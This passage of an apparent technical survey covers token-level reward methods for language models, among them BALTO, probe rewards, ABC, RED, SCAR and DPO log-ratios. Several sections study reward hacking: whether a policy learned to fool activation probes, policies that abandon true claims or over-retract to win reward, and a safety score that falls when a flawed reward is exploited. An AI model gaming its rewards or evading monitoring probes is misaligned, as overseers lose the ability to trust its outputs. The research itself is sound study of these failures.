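| 4B, GRPO, share of claims | 88.0 / 92.8 | 93.1 / 50.9 | 78.2 / 43.6 |
| 4B, FSPO | 95.8 / 98.5 | 87.3 / 57.3 | 77.4 / 42.9 |
| 4B, BALTO | 99.0 / 96.2 | 94.0 / 56.7 | 88.7 / 42.1 |

BALTO had the highest faithfulness in all six cases. It beat the best alternative by 3.1 points on average, with leads ranging from 0.8 to 6.7 points, and the smallest leads could be noise. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from reinforcement learning with this evaluator, whatever the unit of reward. On FinLLM-Eval, GRPO raised the 8B policy from 34.6% to 91.7%, and BALTO added less than a point, though its answers kept more claims.

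Both measures have weaknesses. Informativeness is a count of claims, so padding raises it as much as useful content does. Li and colleagues multiply the two measures into one score. On that score, BALTO beats every other training method but falls below the untrained 4B model on RAGTruth (53.3 against 62.2) and FinLLM-Eval (37.3 against 57.1). The comparison is a bit unfair to the trained policies, because the untrained model's answer is the reference and gets the full informativeness score by definition. A second answer from the untrained model to the same question would often contain fewer claims. Still, BALTO's 4B policy made fewer claims than the untrained model in more than half of its answers about finance.

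The faithfulness results have a more familiar problem, which is that the same evaluator produced the training signal and the test scores, so a policy that learned to exploit its mistakes would score well. Every reinforcement learning method in the comparison had this advantage, but BALTO also learned from the evaluator's quotations. Two checks did not involve that evaluator. A different model, DeepSeek-v3.2, preferred BALTO's answers in 11 of 12 comparisons with the other methods on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval. The exception was the 4B policy trained on the share of correct claims, which beat BALTO 57.7% of the time on FinLLM-Eval. On ConFiQA, where a program matches answers against the expected ones, BALTO's 8B policy scored 80.2%, compared with 74.4% for the best alternative and 70.6% before training. BALTO's 4B policy gained much less, rising from 36.8% to 38.6%.

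### Testing the balance and the marks

Li and colleagues also trained the 8B policy with other weights on supported tokens. The numbers are again faithfulness and informativeness.

| Weight on supported tokens | ConFiQA | RAGTruth | FinLLM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| N⁻/N⁺ | 97.5 / 96.2 | 98.4 / 71.1 | 92.5 / 57.9 |
| 0 (penalties only) | 91.3 / 92.2 | 86.0 / 64.0 | 78.2 / 36.1 |
| 0.3 | 84.0 / 93.2 | 56.0 / 81.3 | 40.6 / 62.4 |
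| 1 | 76.3 / 90.2 | 72.2 / 89.8 | 49.6 / 77.4 |

These results mostly fit the argument about length. Penalties alone led to fewer claims on all three benchmarks. Fixed bonuses led to more claims on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval, with far more errors among them, and on FinLLM-Eval a bonus of 0.3 left the policy only six points more faithful than before training. But length can't be the whole explanation. A policy that makes fewer claims should have fewer chances to be wrong, but the one trained on penalties alone was less faithful than BALTO's. Perhaps the bonus also helps the policy learn what to write in place of an error. The exact ratio may matter less than having a small bonus. On FinLLM-Eval, doubling it lowered faithfulness by only 2.3 points and informativeness by 3.8, whereas halving it lowered them by 5.0 and 14.5.

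In another test, penalizing the entire false claim instead of its smallest wrong part lowered faithfulness on FinLLM-Eval from 92.5% to 82.4% and informativeness from 57.9% to 46.8%. This is good evidence for marking errors precisely, since the evaluator and the algorithm stayed the same. Precise marking also adds little time here. The evaluator has already identified what is wrong with a claim, so having it quote the error took only 3% more detection time, or about 1% of a training step.

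People checked the evaluator's marks on 90 answers. Of the claims it labeled hallucinated, 81.3% were, and it found 92.4% of all hallucinated claims. Within the claims it correctly labeled hallucinated, 94.6% of the tokens it marked were erroneous. False penalties therefore came more from misjudging whether a claim was supported than from mislocating the error within it.

Li and colleagues then added errors on purpose. Ignoring 20% of the wrong tokens lowered faithfulness on FinLLM-Eval to 87.5%, while penalizing 20% of the supported tokens lowered it to 76.5%. They conclude that false penalties do more harm than missed errors, as Wang and colleagues also argued about written critiques. But the experiment doesn't show that one false penalty is worse than one missed error, because supported tokens are much more common than wrong ones. In the 300-token answer above, penalizing a fifth of the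 supported tokens would create 20 false penalties, while ignoring a fifth of the wrong ones would remove fewer than two correct penalties.

### The variance theorem

Policies learn from a sample of answers, so every update contains some noise. Li and colleagues prove that BALTO's updates can be less noisy than GRPO's under certain conditions. Their proof compares the variance of the update among answers with the same length, reward and token labels. It assumes that every token contributes noise of the same size and shape, with variance σ², but allows the noise at different tokens to be correlated.

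Ignoring signs, BALTO's weights add up to 2N⁻, half from the wrong tokens and half from the supported ones. If the noise at all these tokens combined in the worst possible way, the variance would be (2N⁻)² × σ². It can't be higher than that. GRPO gives all T tokens of a response the same weight, and the square of that weight averages 1. Its variance is then at least T × σ², provided that the noise at different tokens doesn't cancel out on average. BALTO's variance is therefore certain to be lower if

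4 × mean of (N⁻)² < T

With T = 100 and two wrong tokens in every answer, the left side is 16 and the condition holds easily. But longer answers usually contain more errors, and the left side grows with the square of their number. If 2.77% of the tokens are wrong in every answer, as in the pilot's average, the condition becomes

4 × (0.0277 × T)² < T, or T < 326

An answer of 326 tokens would have nine wrong tokens. At the pilot's median of 1.87% wrong tokens, the limit would be about 715 tokens. Variation between answers makes the condition stricter, because the mean of the squares is then larger than the square of the mean. Successful training relaxes the condition, which holds for answers of up to 2,500 tokens once only 1% of tokens are wrong.

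The theorem guarantees nothing for longer answers, but BALTO's variance isn't necessarily higher there, because the proof compares BALTO's worst case with GRPO's best case. If the noise at different tokens is uncorrelated, the variance is the sum of the squared weights. For an answer of 1,000 tokens with 28 wrong and 300 supported, that sum is about 31 for BALTO and 1,000 for GRPO. Correlations in real models could raise or lower this ratio.

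The actual training also differs from the theorem because it divides GRPO's update by the response length and BALTO's only by the number of factual tokens. In the example, this reduces BALTO's advantage from a factor of 33 to about 3.5. The proof also leaves out the variation between answers with different labels, so it doesn't show which method has lower total variance. Li and colleagues acknowledge these limits and describe the theorem as a motivation rather than a tight guarantee.

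They did measure smaller updates on RAGTruth, with an average gradient size of 0.020, compared with 0.145 to 0.214 for the methods that score whole responses. But an algorithm that gives most tokens a weight of zero should produce smaller gradients anyway. Learning depends on the noise relative to the useful part of the update, which gradient size alone doesn't measure.

A second theorem describes what happens in GRPO when errors become rare. If a share p of answers is free of errors, each answer with an error gets an advantage of −√(p/(1−p)), whose size grows without limit as p approaches 1. In practice, the group size limits this penalty. BALTO's experiments used groups of eight, where the most extreme penalty is −√7, or about −2.6. BALTO's own weights stay between −1 and 1 only while wrong tokens don't outnumber supported ones. For an answer with three wrong tokens and one supported token,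 BALTO's formula would give the supported token a weight of +3.

### Reading doubt from activations

Checking every claim with a language model is expensive, especially when the checker has no document to consult and has to search the web. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of these checks with probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally at each token. These activations may contain information about whether a claim is true even if the model writes the claim confidently. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) had already used probes to detect false names, dates and other details in long answers. *Features as Rewards* takes its question set, LongFact++, from that paper and uses probes to compute rewards.

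The starting policy was Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, and a frozen copy of it supplied the activations. For the labels, the frozen copy wrote about 77,000 long answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted about five million claims from these answers and checked each claim twice with web search. It found support for 65.5% of the claims and none for 22.9%, and the rest were unclear. A typical answer had 65 claims, about 15 of them unsupported.

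Four probes learned from Gemini's labels:

- The localisation probe predicts, for each token, whether it belongs to the same claim as the token before it, which divides the answer into claims.
- The classification probe reads all the tokens of one claim and estimates the probability that the claim is false.
- The correction probe reads a proposed correction and estimates the probability that it repairs the error without adding a new one.
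- The retraction probe reads a statement that withdraws a claim and estimates the probability that it withdraws the right part.

Suppose the policy writes the Lyon answer during training. The localisation probe picks out "in Lyon", and the classification probe gives it a 0.9 probability of being false. Because this is above the 0.7 threshold, the policy receives the claim again in a separate context and has to maintain, correct or retract it. It writes 32 responses. One might place the tower in Paris, and another might express uncertainty about the city.

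The frozen copy of Gemma checks that each response is readable and specific and does what it set out to do. An acceptable correction receives a reward equal to the correction probe's probability, capped at 0.95. Retractions are easier, so they receive at most about two thirds as much. Maintaining the claim receives no reward. Each response's advantage is based on how its reward compares with the average reward of the 32 responses.

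The reward therefore applies to a whole correction or retraction, not to each of its tokens, and training never penalizes "Lyon" itself. Only the localisation is token-level, and it determines what the policy has to reconsider. BALTO, by contrast, uses the detector's marks as the weights. Because the localisation and classification probes are not part of the reward, the team could keep using them to monitor the trained policy.

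### Where the fall in hallucination came from

Prasad and colleagues report that the complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. In this system, the probes keep checking answers after training and have the policy insert corrections as it writes. The system uses the reward probes to choose each correction from 32 candidates. The averages from three evaluation runs show how the 58% reduction breaks down.

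| Stage | False claims per answer | Share of the original number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained policy on its own | 15.8 | 10% |
| With corrections inserted while it writes | 9.6 | 35% |
| After counting errors resolved and true claims spoiled | 7.4 | 13% |

The largest part of the 58% reduction in false claims comes from inserting corrections. A model that has just read its own admission of an error makes fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. With the same probes and inserted corrections, even the untrained model reached a reduction of about 31%. Supervised training on the graded corrections and retractions raised that to 39.4% in a single run, and reinforcement learning with probe rewards accounts for most of the rest. Without the probes, the trained policy is only 10% better than the original model, a by-product of learning to correct errors. This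 gain did not come from making fewer claims, since the number per answer hardly changed (63.4 against 63.6).

In use, about 85% of the claims that the classification probe flagged were false, and it found 56% of all false claims. Of the false claims it found, the policy corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the rest. In one example, the policy had invented the parties in *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real US Supreme Court decision, and then retracted its claim that the case existed.

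The probes also graded corrections better than the model they came from did. When the team picked the best of 256 corrections using Gemma's written grades of its own work, the policy corrected or properly retracted 22% of the errors it was shown. Choosing among the same 256 with the probes raised this to 34%. In an earlier version of the project, a policy trained on Gemma's written grades hallucinated more than before.

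### The cost of probe rewards

Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Using Gemini with web search instead would have cost an estimated $344,064, or 90 times as much, based on 32,768 responses per step and $35 per thousand searches. But the $3,818 doesn't include the cost of labeling the probes' training data. Gemini checked about five million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded some 660,000 corrections and retractions. At the same price, with one search per request, this labeling would cost roughly $60,000. Including it would bring the saving for a single run closer to a factor of five or six, though the saving grows if a team can use the same probes for several runs.

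### Did the policy learn to fool the probes?

A policy that trains against a probe on its own activations could learn to change the activations without changing the text. Prasad and colleagues prevented this by running the reward probes on the frozen copy, whose activations the policy can influence only through the words it writes. The policy could still learn wording that the probes overrate, so the team used Gemini to grade the results. Without any selection among candidates, the share of detected errors that Gemini judged the policy to have corrected or properly retracted rose from 17% before training to 52% after 360 steps. If the policy had only learned wording that the probes overrate, this share should have stayed flat or fallen.

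They also ran the reward probes on the trained policy's activations instead of the copy's, and used them to choose among candidate corrections. The success rates were practically the same, which suggests that training hadn't disturbed the information the probes rely on. Neither check is fully independent, since Gemini both produced the labels for the probes and graded the final results. If Gemini treated a false claim as true, the probes could learn to reward that claim and the evaluation would mark it correct. The team manually checked more than 500 examples to reduce this risk. They acknowledge that a policy might learn to evade the probes with more training.

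Their data do show that the reward trained the policy to abandon true claims when the classification probe flagged them by mistake. The untrained model defended such claims in roughly 37% of cases, and the trained policy almost never did. The fault lay in the reward rule rather than the probes, because it gave no reward for maintaining a claim and some reward for nearly any well-formed correction or retraction. The probe wrongly flagged about one true claim per answer, so the harm was small compared with the errors removed, and the 58% already includes it. But a policy like this might also give up a correct answer when a user wrongly challenges it.

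Early in training, the policy learned another shortcut, which was to retract claims instead of correcting them. After 60 steps, it properly retracted about half of the detected errors and corrected fewer than 3%, presumably because retracting a claim is easier than finding the right answer. Training included an adjustable penalty on retractions, meant to keep the ratio of corrections to retractions at 60 to 40, and corrections became more common later.

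### What each detector can miss

An evaluator like BALTO's can only be as good as its reference text. It penalizes "1889" if the document gives another opening year or none at all. ConFiQA also rewards answers that follow the document. If its text placed the tower in Lyon, "Paris" would be the misaligned token. A bank may want this from a model that summarizes the bank's reports, but an answer that matches the document can still be false. Li and colleagues also expect errors where a claim is only implied or depends on a long chain of reasoning. They suggest retrieving evidence from other sources when no document comes with the question, but they haven't tested this.

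A probe needs no document when it runs, but it can only use the information in the model's activations. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that activations mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge, not whether the result is true. If a model invents a citation, a probe has a good chance of detecting it. But if the model has learned a popular misconception, it recalls the false claim as it would a true one, and the activations may look alike. The paper finds such errors more often on well-known topics and recommends checking claims against outside sources. Methods that measure a model's uncertainty have a similar weakness. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites earlier work in which they mostly failed on errors made with high certainty. The classification probe in *Features as Rewards* was trained on web-checked labels, which may help with some of these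 cases, but it still missed 44% of the false claims.

Prasad and colleagues propose combining the two approaches by sending a claim to a more expensive checker when the probe is unsure. That would save money and catch some of the errors the probe misses. It wouldn't catch a misconception that the probe confidently accepts, because that claim would never reach the checker. Finding such misconceptions would require also sending the checker a random sample of the claims the probe accepts.

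## Dividing a reward model's score among the tokens

Detectors suit factual errors, but people also prefer one answer to another for its tone, clarity or completeness. An ordinary reward model covers all of these in one score. Several methods divide that score among the tokens so that the parts add up to the total. This is called redistribution, and it needs no token labels.

To divide the score, ABC uses the reward model's attention weights, RED uses its scores for unfinished versions of the text, and SCAR uses its scores for versions with parts missing. Suppose a reward model gives the Lyon answer a score of −1. The attention weights and partial scores for this answer below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

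### Shares by attention

Most language models, including reward models, pass information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. In each layer, the model updates its internal state at a token by taking a weighted average of information from other tokens. The reward model computes its score from the state at the last token, so the attention weights there show which tokens the final layer drew on. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use these weights as shares. Their method, attention-based credit (ABC), averages the weights over the layer's parallel attention heads and rescales them to add up to 1 over the response. Then

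token reward = attention weight × score of the whole response

If "Lyon" has a weight of 0.20 and "1889" has 0.35, they get rewards of −0.20 and −0.35. The reward model already computes the weights when it scores the response, so ABC adds almost no computation. But the policy and the reward model must divide text into the same tokens.

Attention weights are never negative, so every token reward has the same sign as the total. Suppose the reward model gives the Lyon answer +2 because its style is fluent. "Lyon" then gets +0.40, twice the average token's reward. The zero of the scale is arbitrary, and adding three points to every score would turn the penalty on "Lyon" into this bonus. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that ABC treats the good and bad parts of a response alike.

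### Changes in the score as the text grows

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, score the unfinished response after each token:

token reward = score up to and including the token − score before it

Suppose "The Eiffel Tower, in" scores +0.1 and "The Eiffel Tower, in Lyon" scores −0.4. "Lyon" gets the difference, −0.5. When the differences are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the full response's score minus the prompt's. If the prompt scores 0, the token rewards for the Lyon answer add up to −1. Unlike ABC, RED can reward some tokens and penalize others in the same response, and its token rewards don't change if a constant is added to every score.

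RED also takes little compute. Like the critic in *TLCR*, it scores every token in one pass, but it uses the reward model's existing scoring layer and needs no further training. An earlier version of the paper, *Redistributing Token-Level Rewards from Sequence-Level Feedback*, illustrates the token-level rewards with a question about whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse. The answer scores 0.80, and its first word, "Yes", gets 0.40 of that.

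### Averages over different subsets

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, borrow the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides the earnings of a group among its members. SCAR divides a response into N units, which can be tokens, phrases or sentences. It keeps some units in their original order, fills the places of the others with blank spaces, and has the reward model score the result. If v(S) is the score with only the units in S kept, and v is 0 when none are kept, the credit of unit u is

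credit(u) = sum over all S without u of [|S|! × (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [v(S plus u) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of units in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of adding the units in which exactly those in S come before u. The credit is therefore the average change in score when u is added, over all orders.

Suppose a grammatical parser divides the Lyon answer into "The Eiffel Tower", ", in Lyon" and ", opened in 1889". Each phrase scores 0 alone, and so do the place and date together. The tower with the place scores −0.4, the tower with the date scores +0.6, and the full answer scores −1. The six orders give these changes:

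| Order of adding the phrases | Tower | Place | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower, place, date | 0 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Tower, date, place | 0 | −1.6 | +0.6 |
| Place, tower, date | −0.4 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Place, date, tower | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Date, tower, place | +0.6 | −1.6 | 0 |
| Date, place, tower | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

SCAR assigns each phrase's credit to the phrase's last token. The next table compares the three splits and includes the remaining invented weights and prefix scores.

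| Token | ABC | RED | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | −0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Eiffel | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Tower | −0.08 | 0 | −0.3 |
| comma | −0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| in | −0.02 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Lyon | −0.20 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| comma | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| opened | −0.10 | −0.3 | 0 |
| in | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 1889 | −0.35 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 |

ABC penalizes the correct date most. RED penalizes "Lyon" more than any other token, but its rewards for the date phrase add up to −0.6, compared with −0.4 for the place phrase. SCAR uses the same reward model but gives the place −0.6 and the date only −0.1. RED follows the order in which the policy wrote the phrases (the first row of the table of orders), while SCAR averages all six rows.

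SCAR also penalizes "Tower", whose exact advantage is zero, because the Shapley value divides responsibility for a false combination among its parts.

Exact Shapley values require a score for every subset, or 8 scores for three phrases, 1,024 for ten tokens and more than 10^150 for a 500-token response. SCAR therefore uses an approximation called the Owen value, which arranges the units into nested groups. For each unit, SCAR tries different subsets within the unit's own group but keeps or removes every other group as a block. The number of scores grows only with the square of the number of units.

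### What the splits add in training

All three papers report that their methods get higher reward scores than PPO with the whole score at the last token. Two of the papers also tested an equal split, which gives every token the same fraction of the score. The table shows average reward scores, which are comparable only within a row.

| New method, task and policy | Score at the end | Equal split | New method |
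|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| ABC, summaries, GPT-J (6B) | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| ABC, dialogue, OpenLLaMA-7B | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| RED, questions, LLaMA-7B | 1.46 | – | 3.48 |
| RED, questions, LLaMA3-8B | 3.97 | – | 5.63 |
| RED, questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 4.16 | – | 4.50 |
| SCAR, film reviews, GPT-2 | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| SCAR, summaries, Pythia-1B | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
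| SCAR, dialogue, OpenLLaMA-7B | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

In the dialogue experiment of Chan and colleagues, an equal split achieved 0.66 of ABC's 0.77-point gain. An equal split doesn't distinguish good tokens from bad ones, so most of the gain apparently came from giving the policy some reward before the end. When they trained GPT-2 to write reviews of up to 160 tokens, training often collapsed with the score given at the end, but it remained stable with every method that spread the reward, including the equal split.

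SCAR's dialogue results contradict this. Splitting the score equally among the tokens did worse than giving it all at the end, although Cao and colleagues used the same kind of policy and Chan's code. Chan's figures are averages during training and Cao's come from test prompts afterwards, which may explain part of the difference. ABC's results are also mixed. It beat ordinary PPO on summaries in Cao's experiments (2.85 against 1.60) but did worse on the questions used to test RED, where it scored −0.43 against PPO's 1.46 with LLaMA-7B. With LLaMA3-8B, ABC scored 2.48, slightly below the policy's 2.51 before reinforcement learning.

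Higher reward scores don't guarantee better answers, so all three teams also used AI judges. On AlpacaEval, an AI judge chose the ABC policy's answers over the PPO policy's 69% of the time. SCAR's policy won 61% of comparisons with PPO on summaries and 56% on dialogue.

RED did less well with the GPT-4 judge than its reward scores suggest. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with those of its starting model. For LLaMA-7B, RED raised the share of wins from 33.5% to 59.5% and reduced losses. For LLaMA3-8B, it raised wins from 38% to 44.5%, but losses also rose, from 25.5% to 31.5%. Wins and losses both rose for Qwen2.5-7B too, so on the two newer models RED mainly turned ties into wins and losses.

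In another experiment, Li and colleagues applied RED to separate reward models for helpfulness and harm. RED usually improved both scores. But with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm without a value function, the helpfulness score rose from 1.33 to 2.27 while the share of safe answers fell from 44% to 37%. If a reward is flawed, dividing it among the tokens can make the policy better at exploiting its flaws.

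They also added random noise to RED's token rewards, as large as the normal variation among the rewards in a response, and adjusted the last reward to keep the total unchanged. RED still outperformed PPO with the whole score given at the last token. This suggests that training can tolerate noisy token rewards, so an improvement in the policy doesn't show that the token rewards are accurate.

Because SCAR needs extra computation, it earned less reward per hour of GPU time than ABC on summaries when its units were single tokens. With phrases as units, it learned enough from each response to overtake the other methods in the same time. The practical version of SCAR therefore rewards phrases rather than individual tokens.

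### Scores for unfinished answers

RED and SCAR both depend on scores for incomplete responses. The reward model learned from pairs of finished responses, so its training loss never includes a score for a fragment such as "The Eiffel Tower, in Lyon". *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model can therefore assign any value to such fragments and still fit the preferences perfectly.

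A reward model that gives 0 to every unfinished answer and the right score to every finished one would solve the training problem perfectly. RED would then give 0 to every token but the last, which would get the whole score, just as it does without RED. A model that gives +10 to the text ending at "Lyon" and the usual scores everywhere else would solve the training problem equally well, but RED would then give "Lyon" a large bonus and the following comma an equally large penalty.

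The theorem shows what the training data permit, which may differ from what reward models do in practice. A neural network uses the same parameters for finished and unfinished text, so some of what it learns from finished text should carry over to unfinished text. Two experiments measured how much carries over.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, took pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harm. They cut both responses to the same length and checked whether reward models still scored the preferred one higher. The models did so in 57% of pairs cut to 5 tokens and 60% of pairs cut to 50, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are less bad than they sound, because reward models also often disagree with people about finished responses, and the first five tokens seldom show which response will be better.

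*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports more encouraging results from comparing scores for partial and finished responses to 50 prompts from the same dataset, using blocks of several tokens. The correlation with the final score was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. The paper concludes that partial scores strongly predict final ones.

For RED, though, a high correlation between partial and final scores isn't enough. Even at 0.97, the part of the final score that the partial score doesn't predict has a standard deviation about a quarter of that of the final scores. Some of this unpredicted part comes from text still to be written, and some may be error. A quarter of a standard deviation matters little when choosing between two long drafts, but it could easily exceed the effect of one token. RED also subtracts one partial score from another, and if their errors were independent,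 the difference would have an error about 1.4 times as large as either score's. The errors at neighbouring tokens probably aren't independent, which would make the error of the difference smaller, but the correlation between partial and final scores doesn't show by how much.

SCAR requires the reward model to extrapolate further, because it scores text such as "The Eiffel Tower" followed by a row of blanks and ", opened in 1889", which doesn't occur in the course of writing as an unfinished sentence does. Cao and colleagues say that the value of a subset would ideally be the average score after the policy filled in the missing units, and they describe the blanks as a practical approximation. They also list the assumption that the reward model can score partial text meaningfully as one of SCAR's limitations.

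### Training the reward model on partial answers

As a remedy, Rashid and colleagues propose showing the reward model unfinished text during training. They cut the two responses in each pair to the same number of tokens and apply the Bradley–Terry formula to the shortened versions, treating the beginning of the preferred response as preferred. If people chose the Paris answer over the Lyon answer, the reward model also learns to prefer "The Eiffel Tower, in Paris" to "The Eiffel Tower, in Lyon".

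This gives partial scores a definite meaning. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the scores of two beginnings gives the probability that a response with the first beginning beats one with the second. The score then predicts how the finished response will fare, much like a value function, and its change at a token resembles an advantage. However, the prediction is for responses like those in the preference data. If the policy has since learned to correct itself after a mistake, the reward model may still score the response as if the mistake would go uncorrected.

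Rashid and colleagues tested the new reward model by using it to steer a language model as it wrote, without training the language model. At each step, the method combines the language model's log-probability for each of the ten likeliest next tokens with the reward model's score for the text including that token. A separate reward model graded the results. For summaries by GPT-2 large, the reward model trained on partial text gave an average score of 2.36, compared with 1.57 for ARGS, an earlier method that uses an ordinary reward model. Part of the gain came from sampling tokens instead of always taking the best one, as ARGS does. With ARGS's choice rule, the new reward model's average was 2.06. In dialogue, the scores were −0.88 and −0.97, a difference well within the margin of error.

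Extra training on a random sample of partial pairs 1.5 times the size of the original dataset achieved nearly all of the gain on summaries and took about an hour and a half on four GPUs. But the labels that partial pairs inherit from the full responses can be wrong, because the better response may have the worse beginning. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) finds that preferred responses are on average already better early on and that the gap grows with length, so the labels are least reliable for the shortest beginnings.

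Xie and colleagues measured this problem with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 as judges in place of humans. The inherited label agreed with the judges' preferences in fewer than 45% of pairs after 5 tokens and fewer than 65% after 50. Ordinary reward models, which are not trained on partial responses, agreed with the judges more than 65% of the time at every length, so by this standard they were better than the label meant to correct them.

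Xie and colleagues therefore keep a partial pair only if a strong ordinary reward model agrees with the inherited label, and they give more weight to pairs on which that model is confident. A pair with a score gap of 2 counts about twice as much as one with almost no gap. This filter relies on a model trained on finished responses, so it may repeat that model's errors on partial ones.

They also tested their reward model by steering generation, with GPT-4 as the judge. For Llama-3.2-3B, the repair raised the share of answers at least as good as the unsteered model's from 56.3% to 57.0% when the method chose one token at a time, and from 68.0% to 74.3% when it chose larger chunks. The larger gain with chunks fits the concern about small differences. Neither paper used its reward model to train a policy with RED, so it is unknown how much the repair would improve token rewards in training.

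### Attention, order and newer methods

ABC avoids the problem of fragments because the reward model scores only the finished response. But attention weights may not show what caused the score. A high weight on a token means that the last layer drew heavily on the state at that token. Earlier layers have already moved information between tokens, so the state at "1889" may contain information about "Lyon". The weight also doesn't show whether that information raised the score, lowered it or left it unchanged.

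Cao and colleagues, who developed SCAR, raise these objections and cite a 2019 paper called *Attention is not Explanation*. They also show a film review in which ABC gives a large share of the reward to the final full stop and almost none to important words near the beginning. SCAR's rewards for the same review aren't obviously right either. In "disturbing to sit through", it gives −1.8 to "sit" and only −0.5 to "disturbing". This is one example, chosen by SCAR's developers, but it shows that a formula with fair rules can still split the reward strangely when the scores it uses are strange.

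*ShapE-GRPO* (2026) raises a different objection to using Shapley values within a single response. The Shapley value treats its players as an unordered group, but swapping two words usually changes a sentence's meaning. SCAR partly addresses this by keeping words in their original order in the text, regardless of the order in which it adds them. But it still averages over cases where later words are added before earlier ones, and the policy never writes that way. *ShapE-GRPO* instead divides a reward among several candidate responses, whose order doesn't matter.

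Other recent methods change how much of the reward the split controls. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) starts from a process reward model, which scores each step of a chain of reasoning. It uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the score is to small changes, to estimate each token's influence on its step. Then

token reward = step reward + η × normalised influence

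where η sets the strength of the adjustment. Scoring an unfinished solution at the end of a step is what a process reward model is for, so there is less extrapolation than in RED. But every token keeps the full reward for its step, so the token rewards no longer divide a fixed total.

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) divides the advantage instead of the reward. It was designed for training with several rewards at once, and estimates how relevant each token is to each reward. A token's weight is

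weight = (1 − β) + β × relevance / average relevance

With β at 0.5, a token four times as relevant as the average gets a weight of 2.5, and an irrelevant one gets 0.5. The weights average 1 over the response, so the total stays the same. In tests on writing database queries, this method had the best average results with both models. The fixed part of the weight limits the harm from a bad relevance estimate, since no token can lose more than half its usual update. But it also gives the correct words in a bad answer some of the penalty every time.

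## Token rewards read from a model's probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every token, and several methods turn these probabilities into token rewards. Unlike redistribution, these methods don't have to divide a single score among the tokens. They usually compare two models on the same text, or one model under two prompts. The best-studied comparison comes from DPO, which trains a policy directly on preference pairs.

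### How DPO's reward becomes a sum

DPO has the same goal as PPO, which is a high reward with a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model. This problem has an exact solution. The best policy gives a response y the probability

p(y) = p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where p₀ is the probability under the reference model, r(y) is the reward for the whole response and β is the strength of the penalty. Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

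r(y) = β × log(p(y) / p₀(y)) + β × log Z

Any policy is therefore the best policy for some reward, which can be calculated from the policy's probabilities. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so the term with Z cancels. DPO uses the remaining log-ratio in place of the reward model's score and trains the policy to maximise the probability of the labellers' choices under that formula.

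A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and each token contributes

token reward = β × (log p(token) − log p₀(token))

This is PPO's KL penalty with the sign reversed, except that p comes from a model that has finished DPO training. A token's reward is positive if DPO made the token more likely in its context and negative if less likely. Computing the rewards requires one pass of each model over the text and no token labels.

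### What a single term measures

The sum is exact, but that alone doesn't make each term a fair measure of what its token contributed. *From r to Q\** proves that under certain assumptions it is one. For the best policy,

β × log(p(token) / p₀(token)) = reward at this token + value after it − value before it

where the value also subtracts the KL penalties still to come. The right-hand side is an advantage, the quantity that a training update needs. As with an exact value function, it makes no difference whether the −1 for a false answer arrives at "Lyon" or at "1889". Token rewards that differ only in such timing lead to the same best policy and predict the same preferences. The paper proves that every token reward consistent with the Bradley–Terry formula has an equivalent in log-ratio form.

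Each comparison between whole answers constrains only their two totals, but comparing many answers that share a beginning determines how each total is split among tokens. If people compared enough answers to one prompt, answers starting with "The Eiffel Tower, in Lyon" would turn out worse than other answers starting with "The Eiffel Tower, in", and the term for "Lyon" reflects that difference.

Suppose the reference model writes "Lyon" in one answer out of twenty and "Paris" in the rest, and makes no other mistakes. A false answer gets a reward of −1 and a true one gets 0, and β is 0.5. The best policy multiplies the probability of each Lyon answer by e^(−2), or about 0.135, and rescales. The probability of "Lyon" falls from 0.05 to 0.007, which gives it a token reward of −0.98. "Paris" gets +0.02. No other token's probability changes, so the rest get zero.

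The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to sums of token rewards, that both responses start from the same prompt and run to the end, and that the policy is the best one for the true reward. Real preference data often contain only one pair per prompt, so the network has to generalise from other prompts for nearly everything. The last two columns of the table show invented probabilities for a policy trained on such data.

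| Token | Reference model | Best policy | Reward | Realistic DPO policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Lyon | 0.05 | 0.007 | −0.98 | 0.01 | −0.80 |
| opened | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 | −0.35 |
| 1889 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.70 | +0.08 |

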